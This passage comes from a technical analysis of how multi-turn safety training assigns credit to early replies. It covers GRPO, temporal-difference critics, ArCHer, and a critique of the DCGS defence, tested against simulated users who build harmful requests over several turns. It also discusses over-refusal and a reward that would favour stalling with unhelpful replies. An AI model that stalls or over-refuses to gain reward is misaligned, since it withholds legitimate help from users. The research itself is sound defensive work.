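The gain is small, however. Receiving the instructions piece by piece lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, and removing the models' own words recovered roughly a seventh of that loss. The average also combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding, where the model often needs its earlier work. Scores for DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.149.

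In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model's earlier reply caused an error in a later one. A user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The model reused a setting from its earlier answer that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when it couldn't see that answer.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. This is weaker support for giving credit to single turns than it seems, because each conversation had about six replacements and so about six chances to improve. Counting any failure in five turns has the same weakness. The conversations were also chosen because they had failed, so on tasks marked right or wrong, their scores could only stay the same or improve.

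Chance probably plays some part in these results. When 60 of the largest effects were tested twice more, only 43 came out the same way all three times. Rerunning the same conversations without any edit would show how many recover by luck.

The results for individual replies are more useful for credit assignment. On average, replacing a reply made no difference 57.6% of the time, helped 31.5% of the time and hurt 10.8% of the time. Earlier replies had slightly larger effects, but the correlation between a reply's position and its effect was weak. A method that gave extra credit to every early reply would therefore often reward or punish replies that made no difference.

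These scores measure task correctness, and a mistake in a calculation may not spread through a conversation the way a concession to a harmful request does. Li and colleagues also kept the user's messages fixed, so their results don't show how a different reply would have changed what the user said later. The effect of an early reply in a real conversation could be larger or smaller.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

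A researcher could separate these explanations by testing the same model on the same harmful goals under five conditions and checking in each whether any reply gave harmful help.

| Condition | Set-up | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | One request in a fresh conversation | Starting point |
| Repeated attempts | As many requests as the conversation has turns, each in a fresh conversation | More tries |
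| User history | All the user's messages in one conversation, with neutral filler for the model's earlier replies | What the user wrote, and the length |
| Full history | The same user messages with the model's real replies | What the model said |
| Different start | A different reply at turn one, after which the user and the model continue freely | How the user reacts |

Each request in a fresh conversation would have to make sense by itself, because a message such as "and the next step?" means nothing without the earlier turns. The researcher would also need to run each condition many times, and include benign users to measure over-refusal.

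There would be little evidence that history makes the model less safe if repeated attempts alone produced as many failures as the full conversation. If failures rose only with the user's history, the remedy would be to improve how the model interprets the conversation at the last turn. Only the last two rows test whether an early reply should receive credit or blame.

None of these studies ran all five conditions on a safety measure. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried something close to the last row in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They compared three policies: regular reminders of reality, a single safety instruction and no intervention. They tested each policy in only nine 12-turn conversations, one per simulated user. The judges scored each conversation as a whole, so the scores don't show at which turn one policy began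 to do better than another.

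## Why does delayed reward make safe behaviour hard to learn?

An early reply can change what happens at turn five, but the defender has to learn this from a score that arrives four turns later. In the five-turn example, asking the purpose at turn one has an action value of 0.71, against 0.455 for answering in full. These values are averages, and the defender has to recover the difference of 0.255 from individual conversations that each end in +1, 0 or −10.

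### Noise

A full answer leads to +1 in 85.5% of conversations, to −10 in 4% and to 0 in the rest. The variance of its return is the average squared return minus the square of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = 0.855 \times 1^2 + 0.04 \times 10^2 - 0.455^2 \approx 4.65$$

Asking the purpose leads to +1 in 81% of conversations and to −10 in 1%, which gives a variance of about 1.31. If the defender tries each reply $n$ times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sqrt{(4.65 + 1.31)/n}$. The true difference equals two standard errors when

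$$n = \frac{4 \times (4.65 + 1.31)}{0.255^2} \approx 370$$

So the defender needs about 370 conversations per reply, and even with that many, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. To reach two standard errors 80% of the time, the defender would need about 720 conversations per reply.

Policy gradient training takes many small steps without first establishing statistical significance, and errors in different directions partly cancel. A network can also apply what it learns from one opening message to similar ones. The figure of 370 is therefore a guide to the scale of the problem, not a minimum. But it covers only one choice at one turn, with a policy that stays the same for the rest of the conversation. In real training the policy changes after every batch, so older conversations become less informative.

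Most of the variance comes from the rare −10, but a smaller penalty would not help, because it would also shrink the difference between the two replies. With a penalty of 3, the difference would be 0.045, and the defender would need about 1,900 conversations per reply. With a penalty below 1.5, answering in full becomes the better choice.

### Rare harm

GRPO compares conversations within a group, and the groups are usually small. If all eight conversations in a group begin with a full answer, there is a 72% chance ($0.96^8$) that none of them ends in harm. If all eight begin with a question, the chance is 92%. A defender that has learned to ask therefore encounters even fewer of the harmful outcomes that would reinforce asking.

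Groups without harm are uninformative about harm, and they also mislead training by favouring a full answer over a question. Among conversations that don't end in harm, 89% of those that began with a full answer helped a benign user, compared with 82% of those that began with a question. Most groups contain no harm, so the model will learn to ask first only if the few that do contain harm outweigh the rest.

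If the advantage is simply the return minus the group's average, a penalty of 10 gives a harmful conversation a more negative advantage than a merely unhelpful one would get. The usual version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can erase this difference. Suppose seven conversations in a group end at +1 and one ends in harm at −10. After the division, the seven get an advantage of about +0.38 and the harmful one gets about −2.65. The advantages would be exactly the same if the eighth conversation had instead ended at 0 because a benign user went without help. Whenever a group contains only two different scores, the divided advantages don't depend on how far apart those scores are.

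In the example, this makes training favour the reply with the lower return. Each group has eight conversations that start from the same message, half with a full answer and half with a question, and each user is drawn separately from the 90/10 mix. Averaged over these groups, the advantage of a full answer is about 0.065 higher than that of a question, even though its return is 0.255 lower. In Zhang's version of GRPO, which omits the division, the question has the higher average advantage.

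There is also no update from a group whose returns are identical, as *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) notes. That paper trains a model to ask clarifying questions and uses groups of four. In the five-turn example, four full answers would all end at +1 in 53% of groups. A developer could make harm more common by adding malicious users, but above about 43% the defender would learn to refuse.

### One score for every turn

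Because GRPO gives a whole conversation one advantage, a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit, as *When to Ask, When to Answer* points out. *PBSD* (2026), a paper on training search agents, shows this by writing out the gradient turn by turn. Leaving out PPO-style clipping, conversation $i$ contributes approximately

$$A_i\,\big(g_{i,1} + g_{i,2} + \cdots + g_{i,T_i}\big)$$

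where $T_i$ is the number of turns and $g_{i,t}$ is the change to the model's parameters that would make its reply at turn $t$ more probable. The advantage $A_i$ has a subscript for the conversation but none for the turn.

Suppose the model asks the user's purpose at turn one, a malicious user invents a convincing answer, and the model gives harmful help at turn five. The delayed penalty then applies equally to the question and the harmful reply. If the model gives a full answer to a user who happens to be benign, that answer gets the same reward as the later replies that helped.

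A good refusal can even lose credit. If every conversation in a large group begins with a full answer, the average return is 0.455. If a malicious user then makes a harmful request at turn five of one conversation and the model declines, that conversation has a return of 0. This is below average, so every turn gets a small penalty, including the refusal that prevented the harm. Harmful help at the same turn would get about −10.5, so over time the refusal still becomes more likely relative to harmful help. But the model only learns this difference after giving the harmful help in training.

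*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this kind of error to GRPO's lack of a critic. The advantage at turn five should compare the outcome with the value of the state at that turn, but GRPO compares it with the average outcome of conversations sampled from the opening message. The paper finds that with rewards at each step, the resulting bias grows with every turn.

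That biases the advantage of a particular state but need not bias the average update, because the effect of subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen reply averages out over many conversations. Harm follows 1% of questions at turn one and 4% of full answers, so without the division by the standard deviation, uniform credit eventually favours the question. However, the updates are noisy. Zhang estimates that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns, and cites experiments in which agents trained with one score per trajectory fell into repetitive behaviour. Zhang also claims that the signal for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns, but this is only a rough estimate.

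A conversation's length can also affect its credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO that copies each trajectory's reward to all its turns before averaging, so long trajectories count for more in the average. If six safe conversations of five turns each get a reward of +1 and two harmful ones of ten turns each get −1, the harmful ones have an advantage of −1.73 when each conversation is counted once, but only −1.22 when each turn is counted, because the long failures pull down the average they are compared with.

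### Discounting

A discount of 0.9 leaves 66% of a turn-five reward at turn one, as in the earlier calculation, and 0.5 leaves only 6%.

If all the reward arrives at turn five, discounting doesn't change which reply is better at turn one. It shrinks both returns and their noise by the same factor, so asking still has the higher return and the defender still needs 370 conversations. Discounting becomes a problem when early turns earn their own rewards, for example if a judge adds 0.1 for a full answer at turn one because it is more helpful in the moment.

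| Discount | Share of a turn-five reward left at turn one | Lead of asking, from turn five | Lead of asking after the 0.1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.255 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.016 | −0.084 |

With this bonus, the full answer wins at any discount below about 0.79.

The effect of discounting also depends on whether it applies per turn or per token. If each reply has 300 tokens, the reward at turn five is about 1,200 tokens away from turn one. A discount of 0.999 per token keeps 30% of that reward, and 0.99 keeps almost none.

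Developers may still want to discount later rewards. What happens many turns after a reply depends on much besides that reply, and giving later rewards less weight removes some of that noise.

### Full returns or estimated ones

Noise is also the reason for using a critic. Averaged over enough conversations, the full return from turn one equals the action value, so it is unbiased. But it includes the chance effects of everything that followed. The alternative is bootstrapping, which replaces the rest of the conversation with the critic's estimate of how it will go. The basic quantity is the one-step error:

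$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

At turn one, this compares the critic's estimate after the user's second message with its estimate before the first reply. A user who has just received a full answer reveals little about their intentions, so the new estimate hardly varies between conversations and most of the variance of 4.65 disappears.

The drawback is that any error in the critic's estimates directly distorts the credit. A critic trained on conversations that happened to contain no harm would value the full answer at 0.89 and the question at 0.82, the same misleading figures as before. More conversations won't correct this unless the critic learns from them.

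Generalised advantage estimation, which Zhang describes as a compromise between the two, adds up the one-step errors from later turns and gives each less weight the later it comes:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the next step counts, to 1, where the sum becomes the full discounted return minus the critic's estimate for the current state. Suppose there is no discounting and the critic predicts a good ending until the harmful reply at turn five. With $\lambda = 0.95$, 81% of the prediction error at turn five reaches turn one, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ only 6% does. If the critic detects danger late, a low $\lambda$ therefore reduces the penalty on early replies just as a heavy discount would.

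Critics may be weakest on those early turns. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, notes that value networks trained on final outcomes tend to predict nearly the same value for every early step. In Emadi's model, each step blurs the effect of earlier ones, so the signal from step $t$ of $H$ fades as $\eta^{H-t}$, with $\eta$ below 1. A nearly constant prediction is then the best one the data support.

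With $\eta = 0.85$, about half the signal remains after four steps, so a five-turn conversation is short enough to learn from. After 49 steps, only about 0.03% remains. Running more conversations in parallel gives limited help. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.25, then by Emadi's limit they can never provide more information than four independent conversations. The experiments use artificial processes and school mathematics, so they don't show how fast the signal fades in dialogue. Some fading is also harmless. If the model can recover from a poor first reply, the outcome carries less information about that reply because the reply matters less.

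### Hidden intent

The right credit for the first reply depends on whether the user is malicious. Answering in full is better than asking by 0.05 if the user is benign, but worse by 3 if the user is malicious.

After a full answer, about 2.2 of the variance of 4.65 comes from not knowing the user's type. If a trainer knew each simulated user's type and compared only conversations with users of the same type, about 210 conversations per reply would be enough, instead of 370.

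Extra conversations can overcome that kind of noise, but not the problem in the example from Zhang's survey, where the log doesn't determine even the sign of the credit. Let $Z$ be a hidden fact about the user that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every user writes the same text. The logged reply $A$ always equals $Z$, and the outcome $R$ is always 1. Two different worlds would produce this log:

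| Hidden fact | Logged reply | Logged outcome | Outcome of the other reply in world 1 | Outcome of the other reply in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $Z = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, reply 1 works for everyone and reply 0 works for half the users, so reply 1 is better by ½. In world 2, these success rates are swapped, so reply 1 is worse by ½. No method that uses only the text, replies and outcomes can distinguish the two worlds.

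The construction only works if the reply matches something missing from the transcript. This could happen in logs from human support staff who could see a customer's account, or from a product whose hidden settings affected its answers. It doesn't happen when a defender chooses its replies at random using only the transcript. Both kinds of user then get both replies, and a large enough sample shows which reply is better.

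Zhang states two conditions for learning from logs. Given the recorded state, the choice of reply must be unrelated to how each reply would have turned out, and both replies must have some chance of occurring. These conditions are therefore a bigger obstacle for DPO trained on old conversations than for PPO or GRPO trained on new ones. But new conversations can also fail the second condition if the defender almost never asks a question.

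### Is outcome feedback really harder to learn from?

These difficulties suggest that scoring each turn would make learning much easier, and early experiments outside dialogue supported this. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a reward model trained on scores for each step picked out correct mathematical solutions better than models trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that such gaps probably come from the algorithms. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from one total per trajectory is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Their method looks for a per-step reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals. It uses this function to fill in the missing rewards, then runs an ordinary algorithm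 on the completed data. With high probability, the error in judging a new policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. $C_{sa}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a given state and action and how often the policy that produced the data did.

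The estimated rewards for each turn could add up to the correct total even if they were individually wrong, for example if turn one's were too high and turn two's too low. The proof rules out large errors of this kind because many trajectories pass through the same state and then separate, so errors that cancel along one path will not cancel along all the others. Conversations rarely share states like this, because a state that includes the whole transcript almost never recurs.

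| Assumption | Does safety dialogue meet it? |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy produced all the data in advance | Yes for training on logs, no for PPO and GRPO |
| The next state depends only on the current state and action | Yes, if the state is the whole transcript |
| The total is a sum of per-step rewards from a known class of functions | Possibly, if the state is the whole transcript |
| The data cover the states and actions the new policy will reach | Usually not, if the state is the whole transcript |

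Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is a problem for language models that append tokens to their context, because covering states then amounts to covering whole trajectories. The same reasoning should apply to replies appended to a transcript. Suppose the new policy gives a certain reply 90% of the time and the old one gave it 50% of the time. A conversation that contains this reply at every turn is $1.8^5 \approx 19$ times as likely under the new policy after five turns, and about 127,000 times as likely after twenty. The number of conversations needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to this ratio. Emadi says the theorem doesn't apply to long reasoning chains because coverage worsens exponentially.

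A shorter state, such as the topic and the latest message, would recur more often. But it would merge conversations whose histories call for different replies, and a sum of separate rewards could no longer express a harm that the user assembled from several answers. Safety dialogue can therefore satisfy the assumption about rewards or the one about coverage, but it is hard to satisfy both. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that generalises well across similar transcripts may learn without them.

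The sum matters because a conversation is safe only if every reply is safe. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study objectives of this kind, where a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds. Even with good coverage, the number of trajectories needed in the worst case grows as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Their bound requires 8 trajectories for five steps and about 262,000 for twenty. In that worst case, almost every logged trajectory fails, so the outcome is rarely informative. Most conversations in the five-turn example end without harm, so the worst case probably has little bearing on it.

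The theorem also doesn't settle what happens when the learner collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find that the near-equivalence still holds if a limited set of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of trials needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, while the number needed to learn from per-step rewards stays manageable. Outcome rewards may therefore not be enough, even in short conversations.

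Even where the two kinds of feedback are equivalent up to polynomial factors, those factors can be large. Ren and Xie show that learning from outcome labels for a summed reward requires an extra factor of $H$ in the number of trajectories, or roughly five times as many for five turns. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on checking chains of reasoning, derives a ratio of $n/\ln n$ for $n$ steps, which is about 3 for five steps and 6.7 for twenty. The thesis describes this ratio as compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues.

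An outcome also reveals more about a step when the two are closely linked. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model trained only to predict whether a solution is correct can learn to track individual steps if those steps largely determine the result. The link is loose in the five-turn example. If the defender answers in full half the time and asks half the time, a harmful ending raises the probability that it answered in full from 50% to 80%. An ending without harm, which is far more common, lowers it only to 49%.

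A more basic limitation is that the theorem counts only what each step contributes directly to the total reward. It compares learning from these per-step rewards with learning from the total alone. In the five-turn example, all the reward arrives at turn five, so the rewards for turns one to four are zero, and revealing them would not help the defender learn whether to ask.

At turn one, the defender needs the advantage as its reward, because the advantage includes the consequences of the reply. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage under any policy as the reward for each step doesn't change which policy is best. Using the action value can change it, because each turn's value includes the same later outcome, so adding the values up counts that outcome repeatedly. A turn-level score for immediate helpfulness also lacks this guarantee.

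## How can a learned value function carry a late outcome back to an early reply?

A good value function can be used to score an early reply before the conversation ends. If the function has learned that conversations tend to go badly from a certain point, a reply that leads there can lose credit immediately. But it first has to learn this from conversations whose outcomes came late, and the standard method is temporal-difference learning.

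### Moving a penalty back one turn at a time

Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the next one. With the one-step error $\delta_t$ defined earlier and a learning rate $\alpha$, the rule is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Suppose a conversation ends in harmful help at turn five and receives a penalty of 10, with no other rewards and no discounting. All value estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The critic trains on this one conversation repeatedly, updating the states from first to last.

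| Pass | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.63 | −3.13 | −6.88 | −9.38 |
| 5 | −0.31 | −1.88 | −5 | −8.13 | −9.69 |
| 10 | −6.23 | −8.28 | −9.45 | −9.89 | −9.99 |

The first pass changes only the estimate for turn five, because every other state leads to one whose estimate is still 0. The penalty then moves back one turn per pass and reaches turn one on the fifth pass. Sutton points out that updating the states from last to first carries the outcome all the way back in a single pass. This requires a finished conversation, which isn't a problem when training on stored ones.

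Real training data also contain conversations that end well, so each estimate settles near an average outcome instead of −10. The same transcript hardly ever recurs, so the critic has to be a neural network, where an update for one conversation also shifts the estimates for similar ones.

Once the estimates are accurate, training can credit an early reply immediately instead of waiting for the conversation to end. In the five-turn example, suppose the defender answers in full half the time and asks about the purpose the other half. The value at turn one is then the average of 0.455 and 0.71, or about 0.58. The estimate falls by 0.13 on average after a full answer and rises by 0.13 after a question. These changes are the advantages of the two replies.

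Sutton uses a board game to argue for learning from a prediction instead of the actual outcome. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there to one that loses 90% of the time, and then happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the unfamiliar position as good, while a temporal-difference method would rate it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. Likewise, a careless first reply that leads to a dangerous point in the conversation deserves blame even if the user then loses interest.

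The method fails if a player who reaches the usually losing position from the unfamiliar one always wins. In dialogue, the two routes lead to different states because the state includes the whole transcript, but the method can still fail this way if the critic gives too little weight to the earlier turns.

### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace speeds up learning by letting one error update several earlier states at once. Each state has a trace that rises by 1 when the conversation reaches that state and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every later turn:

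$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}\{s = s_t\}, \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

In a neural network, the trace is a decaying sum of the gradients of the earlier predictions with respect to the parameters.

With $\lambda = 0$, only the latest state changes, as in the table. The first pass would change the value of turn one to −3.28 with $\lambda = 0.9$ and to −0.31 with $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, every state gets the full correction, which amounts to learning from the final outcome alone.

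Sutton compared seven values of $\lambda$ on the task of predicting at which end a random walk through five states would finish. He averaged the errors over 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner trained on the same walks repeatedly until its predictions settled, $\lambda = 0$ gave the smallest error. When it trained on each walk only once, the best value was about 0.3, because at 0 the outcome was too slow to affect predictions for earlier states. Learning from final outcomes alone was worst in both experiments.

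### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation applies the same fading weights to the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start with a family of estimates that rely on the critic at different points. The $k$-step version counts the actual rewards for $k$ turns and then uses the critic's estimate for the rest:

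$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Their estimator is a weighted average of all of these, in which each extra step multiplies the weight by $\lambda$:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat{A}_t^{(k)}$$

This average works out to the weighted sum of one-step errors given earlier.

An invented conversation shows how $\lambda$ affects the credit each turn receives. The critic's estimate starts mildly positive and drops sharply after turn three, and the conversation ends in a penalty of 10.

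| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate before the reply | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −2.00 | −6.00 |
| Credit with $\lambda = 0$ | −0.13 | −0.15 | −2.30 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Credit with $\lambda = 0.5$ | −1.53 | −2.80 | −5.30 | −6.00 | −4.00 |
| Credit with $\lambda = 0.95$ | −9.04 | −9.37 | −9.71 | −7.80 | −4.00 |
| Credit with $\lambda = 1$ | −10.58 | −10.45 | −10.30 | −8.00 | −4.00 |

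At $\lambda = 0$, the blame goes to the turns after which the critic's estimate dropped. At $\lambda = 1$, each of the first three replies gets slightly more than the whole penalty because the critic's estimate was mildly positive, and the final harmful reply gets the least because the estimate was already low. Even at $\lambda = 0$, a drop doesn't prove that the reply was bad. The estimate may have fallen after turn three because the user then revealed a malicious purpose, which a different reply would not have changed. Such chance effects average out only over many conversations.

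Lowering either $\lambda$ or the discount reduces noise but risks bias. Schulman and colleagues also explain why the two need separate settings. A discount below 1 biases the credit even if the critic is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best discount. That result may not carry over to dialogue if critics are least accurate on early turns, as Emadi's analysis suggests.

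They measure delay with what they call a response function, which is the change that an action makes to the expected reward $l$ steps later:

$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

The discounted sum of these responses is the advantage. In the example, the response to the question at turn one is zero for the first four turns and about 0.13 at the fifth, so immediate rewards don't show the question's benefit. With a perfect critic, the first one-step error would average the full 0.13, and the later errors would average zero.

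### Why language models need two levels

Treating each token as an action makes the delay much longer. In a conversation with five replies totaling 1,500 tokens, a penalty that moves back one step per pass would need 1,500 passes to reach the first token, but only five to reach the first reply if each reply is a single action. But there are far too many possible replies for a learner to compare them all, and a score for the whole reply doesn't by itself give the model a way to write a better one.

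Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, combined the two levels. At the upper level, two networks learn from whole turns. One estimates the action value of a reply, and the other estimates the value of a history. Training moves them towards these targets:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \rightarrow r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_t) \rightarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s_t, a)]$$

At the lower level, a policy gradient method trains the model to write replies, with the advantage $Q - V$ as the reward at the end of each one. This resembles ordinary single-turn training, except that each reply's score includes an estimate of what the reply will lead to.

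The arrangement also lets training reuse old conversations. A record of how the user responded to a given reply stays valid when the policy changes. Only the expected course of the rest of the conversation changes, and the second target updates that expectation by sampling replies from the current policy. The lower level needs no new conversations because it learns from the critic's scores.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the bound on the error in the estimated advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this factor is about 8 for replies of up to 64 tokens and 16 for replies of up to 300. These are worst-case bounds, so the typical difference may be much smaller.

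The ArCHer paper includes a test on Twenty Questions, in which the model must identify a hidden word from a list of 157. The benefit of a question comes only later, as it does when a model asks about a user's purpose. To reach the same score, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Better credit assignment probably explains only part of this difference, because ArCHer also reuses old conversations, which PPO discards.

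Most of these experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards, though one used a model with 7 billion parameters. None of the tasks involved safety. ArCHer still needed thousands of interactions, which is a lot to collect from real people.

CHAI, one of the rival methods, leaves the language model frozen and uses a critic to choose the best of five candidate replies. It improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that choosing among samples from a frozen model leaves little room for improvement. The best-documented attempt to apply a multi-turn critic to conversational safety has the same limitation.

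### Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling

*Robust Critics* proposes a defence called Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS). Before every reply, a frozen language model writes five guesses about what the user wants, each with a short instruction for the reply. A critic gives each guess a score $Q$, and the system samples one guess with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. The model then writes several replies based on that guess, and a second critic helps to choose among them in a similar way.

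The reward for a turn is the sum of two scores, each 0 or 1:

$$r = R_{\text{helpful}} + R_{\text{harmless}}$$

The helpfulness score is 1 only if the user is benign and a language model judges that the reply meets the request. The harmlessness score is 1 if a safety classifier rates the reply as safe, whoever the user is. The trainer can calculate the helpfulness score because it has a record of which simulated users are malicious, but the critic has to infer this from the transcript.

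The reward is 2 for safely helping a benign user, 1 for turning that user away, 1 for refusing a malicious user, and 0 for giving a malicious user harmful help. Giving harmful help and turning away a benign user therefore each lose one point, whereas the five-turn example penalized harm ten times as heavily. If this reward were applied once at the end of that example, a full answer would score slightly higher than a question, 1.815 versus 1.80.

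Adding up the reward over several turns also favours stalling. As *Robust Critics* describes its simulator, a conversation ends when the model completes a benign request, so helping at turn one earns a total of 2. Four safe but unhelpful replies followed by help at turn five earn about 5.9, even with the paper's discount of 0.99. The share of benign requests that the model eventually completes wouldn't reveal this stalling, and it is unclear whether the critic learned to stall.

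The critic is a small scoring network attached to the frozen model. It learns by one-step temporal differences, where $z$ is a guess and $z'$ a guess at the next turn:

$$Q(s,z) \rightarrow r(s,z) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',z')]$$

The system estimates the average on the right by sampling guesses from the frozen model at the next turn. The critic therefore predicts how the conversation would go without a critic guiding later turns, so it may be too pessimistic about an early mistake that a guided defender could still repair. During training, the system always adds two fixed guesses to the five, one that assumes a benign user and one that assumes a malicious user, so that the critic learns about both cases.

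The second critic estimates how much a token contributes by masking it, alone or with one other token, and measuring the change in reward. For example, masking the word "not" in a warning could turn the warning into bad advice. To limit the number of combinations, the critic considers only the tokens that receive the most attention inside the model. It also adds a reward for similarity between the reply and the guess, although a refusal and a harmful answer could both resemble a guess about the same topic.

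This second stage passes credit from later tokens to earlier ones within a single reply. Its reward includes nothing about later turns. Only the first critic assigns credit across turns, and it scores the guess behind a reply and not its wording.

### The sign of the regret term

A guess that works well with benign users may be dangerous if the user is malicious. The robust version of DCGS therefore adds another critic, which compares the reward for each guess with the lowest reward among all the guesses at that turn, $r_{\min}$:

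$$D(s,z) = r(s,z) - r_{\min}(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D(s',z')]$$

*Robust Critics* calls this a regret signal, but regret usually measures how far a choice falls short of the best one. $D$ measures how far a guess improves on the worst one, so a higher value is better. Yet the sampling rule subtracts it:

$$\text{score}(z) = \beta\, Q(s,z) - (1-\beta)\, D(s,z)$$

$\beta$ defaults to 0.2, so a guess's own immediate reward gets a weight of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. If one guess earns 2, another earns 0 and their futures are equally good, the system would pick the first only 23% of the time. This contradicts the stated aim of choosing guesses that do well on average and hold up against malicious users.

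If both critics are exact, then over the whole conversation $D$ equals $Q - M$, where $M$ is the expected sum of the lowest rewards at this and later turns. The printed rule then becomes $-0.6\,Q + 0.8\,M$, which favours guesses that lead to conversations where even the worst guess is safe, but also penalises guesses for having a high value. Replacing the minus with a plus gives $Q - 0.8\,M$, which rewards high value but penalises guesses that lead to such conversations, so neither rule quite matches the aim.

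The most likely explanation is a misprint or a different definition in the code. The robust version still completes at least 90% of benign requests in the main comparison, which would be unlikely under a rule that penalises helpful guesses. The paper's linked code should show which rule produced the results.

### What the improvement guarantee covers

*Robust Critics* proves that its sampling method never lowers the expected score, for any finite number of guesses. The critic gives higher-scoring guesses more weight, so the weighted average of their scores can't be lower than the plain average. With two or more guesses, the method raises the expected score if the frozen model can produce guesses with different scores. As the number of guesses grows, the distribution of the chosen guess approaches a known form of improved policy, which multiplies each guess's probability under the frozen model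 by $e^{Q}$ and rescales the results.

If the three candidates are the replies from the five-turn example and the critic assigns them their true values of 0.71, 0.455 and 0.25, the system would ask a question 42% of the time, answer in full 32% and refuse 26%. The average value would rise from 0.472 with a random choice to 0.507, but the system would still choose a worse reply more than half the time.

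The proof doesn't depend on whether the critic is accurate, so it would hold even for random scores or for the robust score with its sign reversed. According to the abstract, expected return is guaranteed to improve, but the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the critic's estimate. With an exact critic, the guarantee would also apply to expected return for the version without the regret term, because choosing actions with higher true values in every state can't lower the return.

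If the critic's scores can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus $2\varepsilon$. In the example, errors of 0.018 would be enough to remove the guarantee of improvement. Reweighting the five guesses also can't help if they all lead to equally bad replies.

### Results

To test DCGS, *Robust Critics* turned single prompts from four safety datasets into conversations. A language model played a user who worked towards the original request over several turns. It adapted to each reply but, unlike the opponents in some other methods, did not learn from one conversation to the next. The defence success rate is the share of adversarial conversations in which the defender neither gave a harmful reply nor tried to help. The completion rate is the share of benign conversations in which it gave correct and safe help.

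The table gives both rates, in that order, except for HarmBench, which has no benign prompts. The critics and the text both came from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The strongest competing method varies by dataset. CAT is a version of Zephyr trained against attacks, TPO uses written feedback to revise its answers, and DCR is a model trained to reduce over-refusal.

| Dataset | Strongest rival | DCGS, value critic only | DCGS, robust version |
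|---|---|---|---|
| CARES-18k (medical) | CAT: 65.0% / 80.0% | 56.1% / 97.5% | 62.5% / 95.0% |
| WildJailbreak | TPO: 60.0% / 90.0% | 60.5% / 99.0% | 69.0% / 90.0% |
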